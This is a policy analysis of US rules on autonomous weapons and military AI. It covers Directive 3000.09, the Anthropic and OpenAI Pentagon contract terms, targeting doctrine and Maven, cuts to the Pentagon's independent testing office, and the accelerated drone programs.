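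Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power them. As far as the public knows, the Pentagon was not using Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about a future use.

Anthropic's position is similar to the directive's testing rules, which also bar weapons that have not been shown to work. But Anthropic wanted to keep its own veto, whereas the directive leaves Pentagon testers and senior officials to judge whether a weapon is ready. SecurityWeek reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the directive's reviewers, said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

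In his post, Parnell disclaimed any interest in autonomous weapons but demanded terms that would let the Pentagon put Claude in one, provided it passed testing and review. There is a reasonable case for doing both, since a military that depends on a tool does not want to ask the supplier's permission whenever its plans change. But under those terms, only law and Pentagon policy would have limited the use of Claude in weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

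On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

### What OpenAI's contract protects

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines", one of which rules out using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language published with it is weaker, because it allows the Pentagon to use the AI for all lawful purposes and prohibits using it to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

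That condition has less effect than it seems to, because the directive requires human judgment rather than human control. The ban therefore has no effect unless another rule requires human control of the weapon. The directive contains no general rule of that kind, though senior reviewers could impose one on a particular weapon, for instance by approving it on condition that an operator confirms every target.

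The contract then cites DoD Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment. The contract does not mention the senior review or the human-judgment clause. OpenAI maintains that the Pentagon must keep to current standards when using OpenAI's models, even if it changes its policies, because the contract refers to policies "as they exist today".

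Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, disagree. On their reading, "lawful" means lawful at the time of use, and the sentence about testing merely describes the directive without turning it into a contractual duty. Parties who want to fix the law as of the signing date normally write a "freezing clause", and the published terms contain none. The two readings lead to different results only for some changes:

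| Change to the directive | If the contract fixes the 2023 policy | If the contract follows current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Looser testing of AI in weapons | The 2023 testing standard still applies to OpenAI's models | The looser standard applies |
| No senior review | No protection, because the published terms do not mention the review | No protection |
| A weaker human-judgment clause | Little protection, because the terms refer to "human control" | Little protection |
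| A new requirement of human control for some weapons | The contract's ban does not expand, though the Pentagon must still obey its own rule | OpenAI's models may not direct those weapons independently |

Much of the legal argument for the second reading comes from Supreme Court cases about legislation. In 1911, for example, the court held that a railroad could stop honoring lifetime passes it had given a couple in 1871 to settle an injury claim, because Congress had since banned free passes. In a 1996 case about savings banks, it held that a contractual duty to obey applicable law covered future laws too. These cases show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but not that the Pentagon cannot promise a supplier that it will keep testing to an old internal standard. Such a promise would not restrict any legislature, so the question is whether the contract's words make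 that promise.

OpenAI's contract terms probably don't lock in the current directive, although OpenAI has an argument that they do. The contract gives the directive's date, which would be unnecessary if it meant whatever version is in force. But the sentence about human control has no date, and the sentence about testing reads more like a description than a promise. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships for government, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing, but she was speaking for only one of the two parties. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, concluded that the Pentagon must follow its own policies but can change them whenever it wants. At best, then, the contract preserves a testing standard that the Pentagon applies to itself. OpenAI's stated recourse for a breach is to terminate the contract.

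The company's technical safeguards offer more protection because they do not depend on the directive's wording. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, controls the software that screens their use, and has its own cleared staff working with the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which the agreement does not allow. This argument makes sense for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. It is less convincing for drones that still have a link, since a model in a data center could choose their targets, and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the software runs. NSPM-11's policy that no company should be able to disable AI that troops depend on may make such safeguards harder to negotiate.

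### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that commanders follow when they find, rank and strike targets and assess the results. The Pentagon did not publish the text, and Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June. According to a summary of Bloomberg's account in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), existing procedures assume that a human operator initiates each action, while the new doctrine envisages AI initiating some steps under human supervision.

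*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that one can no longer assume a human always pulls the trigger. That conclusion goes too far, because the phrase doesn't specify which actions the AI initiates. They could include firing at a suspected missile launcher, or only sending a drone back for another look at it. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, but gives no ethical guidelines for them.

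Officials played down the change. According to Amoussou, a Defense Department official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision came from several years of work and drew on lessons from operations and progress in AI.

The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) provides some official corroboration that the joint doctrine has changed, but not of what it now contains on AI. The newsletter lists among its 1 May releases a new edition of the Air Force's own targeting doctrine, which incorporates updates from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements for reducing civilian harm. The summary of that edition does not mention AI, although the summary of another publication, on weapons of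 mass destruction, does.

The new doctrine does not exempt any weapon from the directive. A weapon whose software initiates firing while a person only watches would still count as autonomous and, in most cases, need senior review. Doctrine has more influence over the steps before a weapon fires, where the directive mostly does not apply. For those steps, an unpublished document may be one of the main written guides to how much a person must do.

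### Does the directive cover Maven?

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the most prominent software of this kind. It combines data from many sources on a digital map and helps staff find and process targets. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make it a program of record, a status that brings stable funding. By then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes reports that AI systems including Maven proposed, located and ranked targets in Iran and helped assess whether strikes would be legal.

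Generative AI may take on more of this work. In March 2026, a defense official described a scenario to MIT Technology Review, as excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). Staff would give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, considering where aircraft are. People would then check the results.

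As officials describe it, Maven falls outside the directive because it only proposes targets to a person. An officer who accepts a proposed target and orders a missile strike has selected that target, however briefly they reviewed the evidence. The human-judgment clause still applies to the missile's design, but the directive has no standard for the software that influenced the officer's choice.

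Suppose that software assigns a target to an armed drone, and the drone attacks unless an officer objects within 20 seconds. The software and the drone together amount to an autonomous weapon system, because the officer can veto the attack but no person has chosen the target.

A service that wanted to avoid review could still argue that the software that selects targets is not a weapon, and that the drone it directs does not select targets. This argument is flawed because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons requires an operator to have selected the target, and no operator has done so here. But the directive does not specify how to treat a weapon directed by separate software, so the argument has some chance of succeeding.

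Maven does not seem to have reached that point. CSIS describes it as a tool built for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions and directing thousands of uncrewed vehicles in real time. But the Pentagon wants software that does more, and a change in settings, rather than the purchase of a new weapon, could move the dividing line.

### Should the directive cover targeting software?

In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the directive explicitly cover such software. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They point out that the current definition already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, but people still read it as a description of drones and munitions.

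Bondar and Mande draw their evidence mostly from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A typical mission needs three to six people for each small attack drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine operates around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Bondar and Mande argue that only software can coordinate forces of that size, and that it will eventually make targeting decisions too. If they are right, a policy that applies only to individual drones would not cover the software making those decisions.

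The proposed definition would cover the software that commands a drone as well as the drone itself, but Bondar and Mande write that it would go much further and cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that translates intercepted messages or one that decides which satellite images an analyst sees first, though neither selects or engages targets. As CSET points out, decision-support software can help with almost any military process that handles large amounts of varied data, so a rule that broad would be hard to limit.

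It would also be slow, because each substantial change to a targeting program could need a new senior review. That would work against the paper's other aim of getting the United States to experiment with autonomy faster. Exemptions could solve the problem, but the paper does not specify any.

Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) objects to the premise, arguing that human judgment remained central to targeting in the Iran war and that AI had changed how it works without replacing the operators. If so, calling Maven an autonomous weapon would misdescribe it. The objection is sound for software that only advises, but it doesn't address the drone that attacks unless someone intervenes, which is where the CSIS definition is most useful.

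Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, prefers smaller corrections. Tan wants the Pentagon to specify how narrow a "specific target group" must be, so that commanders know whether a swarm may hunt for the scattered members of a formation they selected earlier. The answer affects accountability as well as how the swarm is classified. If the swarm breaks the law of war after the formation disperses, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Tan also wants the directive to explain how its categories apply to AI "agents", which plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

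Precise limits on target groups would be fairly easy to add but could be hard to set. They would remove an ambiguity that a military service could use to avoid review. A strict limit on time or distance might reclassify some existing homing missiles as autonomous weapons, while a loose one would let a swarm search a wide area while officially targeting a group that no longer exists. The article identifies the gap on AI agents but doesn't propose a category for them, which leaves the hardest part of the drafting to the Pentagon.

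Another option is to keep the current definition of a weapon and write separate rules for software that recommends targets or plans strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that would do roughly this. Separate rules look more workable than treating all such software as a weapon, because they could require testing and training without sending every update to three senior officials. A system that can start a strike by itself would still need the full review.

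Widening or narrowing the definition does not ensure that the person approving a target thinks about it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-supported decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Early in the Iran war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military facility. Requiring a person to click "approve" does little to prevent such an error if the person sees only the same data.

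Eli Talbert, in Wondrasek's summary, proposes separating the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorizes the attack. He would also hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment, and require a one-sentence reason for the decision. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* takes nearly the opposite approach, arguing that operators under fire should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing individual targets.

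Talbert's method suits strikes that staff plan hours ahead, when a short delay does little harm, while monitoring suits defense against a mass of incoming drones, when approving each shot would take too long. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is flexible enough to allow both. For planned strikes, however, the Pentagon could require something like Talbert's checks without changing the definition of an autonomous weapon.

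## Are autonomous weapons still tested as the directive requires?

The Pentagon has not publicly changed the directive's testing rules, but since May 2025 it has sharply cut the office that checks whether the military services follow them. No autonomous weapon is publicly known to have reached troops without the required tests, though the cuts have made such a case harder to discover.

### Who tests, and who checks

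The company that builds a weapon usually tests it first. The military service then runs its own developmental and operational tests. DOT&E, which is outside the services, in effect grades their operational testing, according to the magazine article *Test subject*. The office reports its findings to the Pentagon's leaders and to Congress, but it cannot cancel a program. Congress created it in 1983 because lawmakers wanted an auditor that was not also building or fielding the weapons, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

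Senior reviewers run no tests of their own, so they rely on a program's test plans before development and its test results before fielding. DOT&E advises them through the working group but has no vote. If DOT&E has not been following the program, the reviewers have little independent evidence and mostly see tests that a service ran on a weapon it already wants.

DOT&E may matter even more for weapons exempt from senior review, such as a warship's automatic defensive gun, because nobody has to show those weapons' test results to the three senior officials.

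### Have the rules changed?

Neither NSPM-11 nor Hegseth's January 2026 strategy has changed the directive's testing standards, although the strategy treats some testing requirements as obstacles to adopting AI quickly.

Change is more likely in the lower-level policies and manuals on how testers should meet the standards. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" these documents. He wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. DOT&E would then draw on data from a weapon's whole life, including contractors' tests and the use of early versions in operations.

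A good argument for this is that testers who join a program early can find flaws while they are still cheap to fix. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a similar point in December 2025, when it found that most Pentagon testing policies did not reflect leading practices such as involving testers early. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO made 13 recommendations meant to improve testing and get weapons to troops faster.

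Data from early use of an autonomous weapon in operations can help testers judge the next version, but it cannot replace the tests that the directive requires before troops use the first version in operations.

### Why learning software strains the rule

In traditional testing, engineers finish the design before testers try it, and troops receive the version that was tested. Software that learns from data is harder to test this way because retraining it can have unintended effects. When engineers retrain a program to recognize a newly camouflaged tank, they may also make it worse at telling a truck from a missile launcher, with no obvious sign in the code. They therefore have to test the old abilities again as well as the new one.

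Showing that an autonomous weapon rarely picks a wrong target takes many trials. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that a drone does so in fewer than one attack in 100. Even if the drone never makes a mistake, they need 299 trials, because a drone that erred exactly 1 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without an error (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). The 1 percent threshold is only an example, but any demanding threshold would require many trials. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials, so snow, smoke or a new kind of decoy could each require another set. A military service that updates its software every two weeks can't fly hundreds of live attacks for each update.

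The Congressional Research Service counts machine learning among the changes that require new tests under the directive. DOT&E directs this retesting, so its staff must know that the software has changed, judge whether the change matters, and decide how much of the earlier testing to repeat. With fewer people to do this, the retesting requirement can become weaker in practice even if its text stays the same.

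The rule is even harder to apply in two other cases. If a weapon's software keeps learning in the field, each copy can drift away from the version that testers approved and from the other copies. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the software before each mission and retraining it only at base, which at least gives testers a fixed version to examine. In the second case, the software stays the same while the enemy changes. If the enemy covers its tanks with a new kind of netting, the old test results may no longer hold, but no retest is triggered because the weapon itself hasn't changed. Only monitoring the weapon in use would reveal the problem.

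Quade's report describes ways to learn more from limited testing. Testers can use statistics to choose trials, so that a few cover many combinations of conditions, and pool data from separate events. They can simulate situations that no test range can reproduce, provided they keep checking the simulation's predictions against physical tests. They can also build diagnostics into the software to catch failures early. These methods make frequent retesting more feasible, but they require statisticians, engineers and good access to data, and DOT&E lost some of each in 2025.

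A newer instruction on software, signed by the Pentagon's chief information officer, requires more of the services themselves. It took effect on 8 September 2026. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the instruction requires Pentagon organizations to verify that AI meets performance benchmarks before deployment and to monitor those benchmarks continuously in operation. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. These records would help a tester identify what changed between two versions of a targeting program. But the organization that wants the software also checks it, and a benchmark is a weaker test than an exercise against people trying to fool the weapon.

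### What happened to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth signed a memo reorganizing DOT&E. As quoted by DefenseScoop, he told the office to "immediately eliminate" functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to do its core work with 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He also ended its contractor support. He justified the changes by citing an internal review that had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

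Counts of the staff before the cut differ. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. In a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, members of the armed services committees cited GAO for a count of 126 authorized civilian positions. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganization, adds up to 89. The letter and the table both list 30 positions remaining after the memo.

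| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 positions, so accounts that mention only the cut to 30 make its condition look somewhat worse than it was. But 10 of the 15 went to space and cyber. The air and land teams, which presumably handle many of the attack drones, together had 11 positions, down from 33.

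The number of programs that DOT&E oversees fell too, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The watchdog group POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 programs dropped from the list, including the Army's new rifle. The rifle isn't autonomous, and GAO found that several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the total doesn't show how many autonomous weapons lost independent oversight. Some uncrewed systems kept it, and DOT&E's 2025 report has chapters on the Navy's MQ-25 drone and the Army's air-launched effects, a family of drones that aircraft release in flight.

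Even with a shorter list, the remaining staff had trouble keeping up. Action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. When work on a support contract stopped, they lost access to test data for about two months. Cuts to secure workspace made classified programs harder to oversee, which could affect oversight of autonomous weapons if the Pentagon classifies their details. The reorganization also eliminated the senior civilian deputies, who had dealt with the services' program leaders on more equal terms, according to the lawmakers' letter.

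DOT&E's coverage is thinnest in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for prototyping and fielding weapons quickly. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to GAO findings cited in the letter. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. A service that did so with an autonomous weapon would still be violating the directive, but outsiders would be less likely to notice.

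### The proposed budget cut

The office's money has not yet fallen as far as its staff. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the budget document for research and testing, shows the following for operational test and evaluation:

| Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---:|
| 2025, actual | $348.7 million |
| 2026, enacted | $336.1 million |
| 2027, requested | $112.4 million |

Congress kept DOT&E's funding close to its old level for 2026, although the lawmakers' letter describes Hegseth's plan as a budget reduction of almost 80 percent. The 2027 request would cut the 2026 amount by two-thirds, while the Pentagon's whole research, development and testing budget would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion. DOT&E's share of that budget would fall from about 0.16 percent to about 0.03 percent.

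The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) to carry out the office's legal duties. Whether $112 million is enough depends on how broadly one reads those duties. They clearly include overseeing the largest programs, but GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs. If the Pentagon funds only the oversight that the law spells out, it could leave the services to oversee many rapidly developed weapons themselves. At the same time, a pending Senate bill would give DOT&E explicit duties for autonomous weapons.

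### The department's case

The Pentagon defends the cuts by arguing that the services still test their weapons, so removing a second layer of work does not remove the tests. Quade wrote that the office had kept its objectivity and independence while reducing duplication and working more closely with the services. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. Program managers have long complained that DOT&E was too cautious, arrived too late and took too long to report.

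Former senior defense officials accepted part of this argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. They thought a smaller office could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. Their view seems right. It is wasteful for two offices to run the same test, but an office that checks another's test is there to go over the work a second time.

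The department has also offered little evidence that the cuts mostly removed duplication. As of May 2026, it had not supplied an analysis to justify the reorganization, according to the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers wrote, without giving figures, that the services have been reducing their own testing capabilities. If so, the argument that the services can handle the testing is weaker. DOT&E was still analyzing its workload and staffing in June 2026, a year after the cuts.

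### What GAO found about responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, examined the Pentagon's guidance on "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy, and assessed how projects applied six tenets from a 2021 memo. News reports sometimes present the study as evidence about autonomous weapons, but it did not audit compliance with Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction, although the Pentagon had signaled that people should implement them.

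GAO selected ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the defense agencies for intelligence, mapping and threat reduction. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO cautioned that ten cases could not show how common a problem was across the department.

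The answers were mixed:

- Nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.
- Seven said they would continuously monitor the AI's outputs after deployment. Three did not know.
- Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

The result on requirements is probably the most relevant to testing, because contractors build to requirements and testers measure against them. A principle left out of the requirements may never be tested. Reports of identified risks are easier to misread, because a team that looks hard at a new system should find some. The four that had found none may deserve more attention than the six that had.

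Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. Czyz noted that several projects were at an early stage, when a team might not yet have decided how to monitor the finished system. Other gaps came from a lack of help. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four organizations told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during that time. The office running the program had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Bot Mutiny recounts that a Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and that an Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data or algorithms. Missing information of this kind would also hinder weapons testers, who need to know what data the software was trained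 on to guess where it might fail.

It is unclear how many of the ten projects were weapons as the directive defines them. GAO's examples include automatic target recognition and agentic AI. NPR describes the group as weapons and tools, and a caption in Eisner's NPR article says three of the projects included weapons for counter-camouflage and target recognition. The directive's testing standards would apply to target-recognition software inside a missile or an armed drone, but probably not to the same software if it only advised an analyst.

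The study is still indirectly relevant to the directive, because the Responsible AI program is meant to put into practice the ethical principles that AI in weapons must follow. As of April 2026, 29 of the program's 64 planned lines of work were unfinished. An understaffed program gives weapons developers less help in following those principles, which are still mandatory. But the survey ended in August 2025, too early to measure the effects of Hegseth's 2026 strategy.

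The department agreed by email with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the program's staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither as of 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would. Officials had earlier told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring that followed the AI office's transfer to the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025.

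### Has any weapon skipped its tests?

The staff cuts and GAO's AI survey don't show that any autonomous weapon skipped its required tests. A service can test a drone thoroughly without DOT&E watching, and a project can ignore a Responsible AI tenet and still pass every test the directive requires. To show that a weapon skipped its tests, one would have to identify the weapon, establish that the directive covers it, and show which test the service left out or did inadequately.

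The lack of a known case also isn't evidence of compliance. The action officers warned about shortcomings that nobody documents, and those don't appear in public reports. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' letter, although the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. Those reports were among the few places where an outsider could learn that a particular weapon had performed badly or been inadequately tested.

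The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the reports. They also asked him to identify any further programs that DOT&E had dropped since cutting its list to 173, and to explain how the Pentagon would ensure adequate testing of those it had already removed. They set a deadline of 26 August. A full list of the further programs dropped would let Congress check whether any of them is an autonomous weapon and, if so, ask the service for its test results.

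## Have the accelerated drone programs changed or shortened the review?

No public order for the Pentagon's drone programs changes the directive's senior review or exempts drones from it. The orders speed up almost everything around the review and give purchasing authority to officers who have no part in it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have become shorter, because the Pentagon does not publish when they begin or end.

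### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator program in August 2023, seven months after she approved the current directive. Replicator aimed to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) predicted that the program would force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to use in weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say at the time whether officials were assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment.

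Replicator was struggling by 2025. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), its drones had persistent technical faults, connected poorly with existing command systems, and were too expensive and slow to build in large numbers. Some of the systems officials considered turned out to be unfinished or only concepts. The program also had no budget line of its own and no software that could command large, mixed swarms. The article does not list senior review as a cause of Replicator's struggles.

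The drone effort had meanwhile spread beyond Replicator. In an executive order of 6 June 2025, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump directed the Pentagon to buy and train with low-cost American drones. In a 10 July memo, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth promised every squad expendable drones by the end of 2026, starting with units in the Indo-Pacific. The memo mostly concerns small drones, which weigh up to 55 pounds. That month the Army sought companies to help it field up to 10,000 small drones within a year at under $2,000 each, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo*.

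In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and in April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

Only $1 billion of that money was in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and the article called the prospects for such a bill dim. The increase may partly reflect bookkeeping, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covered all unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and sustainment. The Pentagon's total request for drones and counter-drone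 technology was $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth put most unmanned systems and DAWG under a single portfolio manager who reports to the Deputy Secretary. He created the post in a memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026).

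Three months later, on 30 September, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters with "service-like authorities". His reason was that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, the listed contact for the July 2025 memo, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief in the Navy SEALs, lead the team. They plan to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote in a November memo, quoted by Vincent, that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass it.

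### What the orders delegate

No publicly known order gives either Replicator or DAWG the power to approve weapons. Replicator began with a speech, and the public knows DAWG mostly through its budget. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that officials have said little about DAWG's progress and functions.

| Order | Mentions the directive? | Policies rescinded | Who gains approval power | Is weapons approval delegated? |
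|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2025 | No | None | Nobody | No |
| Hegseth's drone memo, July 2025 | No | Two memos on buying drones, from 2021 and 2022 | Colonels and Navy captains may buy, test and train with small drones; the first general, admiral or civilian equivalent above them may approve large purchases | Not senior review; weapons boards must answer requests to arm small drones within 30 days |
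| Portfolio manager memo, June 2026 | No | None | The manager decides whether programs advance and when systems are ready for mass production | Not senior review; the manager may halt fielding |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, announced September 2026 | Not in published accounts | None reported | Undecided | None reported |

The two memos that Hegseth rescinded in July 2025 were about purchasing. The first set procedures for following a law that restricts foreign-made drones, and the second covered exceptions for buying small drones. A military official told Breaking Defense that the memos were burdensome and in some cases went beyond what the law required.

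Hegseth's cover letter is much broader. In it, he promises that "lethality will not be hindered by self-imposed restrictions", and the directive is a restriction that the Pentagon imposed on itself. But the attachment, which contains the actual orders, rescinds only those two documents. It also requires the services to change or delete "internal policies" that overregulate small drones. That probably means the services' own rules, since a service cannot cancel a directive that binds the whole department. A service could, however, delete its own procedure for checking whether a new drone needs senior review. It would still have to submit any drone that needs review, but its staff would have fewer reminders to do so.

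The sentence in the attachment that comes closest to the directive's subject authorizes colonels and Navy captains to test "non-lethal autonomous" small drones in controlled environments. This implies that they may not test lethal autonomous ones on their own authority. The memo is stricter here than the directive, which lets early prototypes and experiments go ahead without senior approval.

The 30-day deadline applies only to the weapons boards. If a drone selects its own targets, a unit could get an answer on arming it within a month and still face a senior review with no deadline. The Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy*, a message that carries out Hegseth's memo, lists 17 reference documents but not the directive. The directive still applies to Marines, but an officer who relied on the message alone could overlook its requirement for senior review.

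The June 2026 memo creates a much more powerful manager. The manager's portfolio includes aerial drones of up to 1,319 pounds, most unmanned boats, underwater and ground vehicles, counter-drone systems, and swarming software, but excludes the largest acquisition programs. As the portfolio's "milestone decision authority," the manager decides whether each program moves to its next stage. Under the 2023 directive, senior review is in addition to such decisions, so the manager's approval cannot replace it.

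The memo keeps the under secretary for policy as the lead on policy and requires the manager to coordinate with that official on any revisions to "governing" autonomy policy, so the drafters evidently assumed that some autonomy policy would continue to apply. That makes it harder to avoid the review by citing a broader sentence, which has the manager "direct all activities to develop, procure, field" and operate unmanned systems on Hegseth's behalf. The manager also has a say in the overdue update of the directive, because the under secretary must coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the manager.

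The manager's rank could also put pressure on one of the reviewers, the under secretary for acquisition, who votes on whether an autonomous weapon may be fielded. Under the memo, the under secretary must now support the manager, who takes precedence on acquisition matters for unmanned systems. The memo does not remove the under secretary's vote, but it may make it harder to vote against a weapon the manager wants.

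Autonomous Warfare Command could change the process more, depending on what Congress allows. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A service usually buys a weapon and a combatant command uses it, so two organizations have reason to ask whether it is autonomous. A command that did both might decide alone that its drones were exempt. Special Operations Command already does both, but the directive explicitly requires it to submit weapons for review. An update could extend that requirement to the new command.

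West and Strasiser have sent mixed signals about how they would treat such requirements. In an open letter in October, they wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". In the same letter, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they proposed measuring success by how fast troops get a working solution instead of by paperwork milestones. Senior review would presumably count as a paperwork milestone.

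### How speed can affect the review without a change of text

The Pentagon wants to buy commercial drones in small lots, refreshed every few months. An autonomous weapon bought this way might skip the first senior review, because that review is supposed to happen before development, which the company would already have finished.

The second review, before fielding, would still apply. But the reviewers would first see the weapon only after its design was fixed, and possibly after the Pentagon had paid for it, so refusing it would cost more. It is not publicly known whether any autonomous weapon has missed the first review this way.

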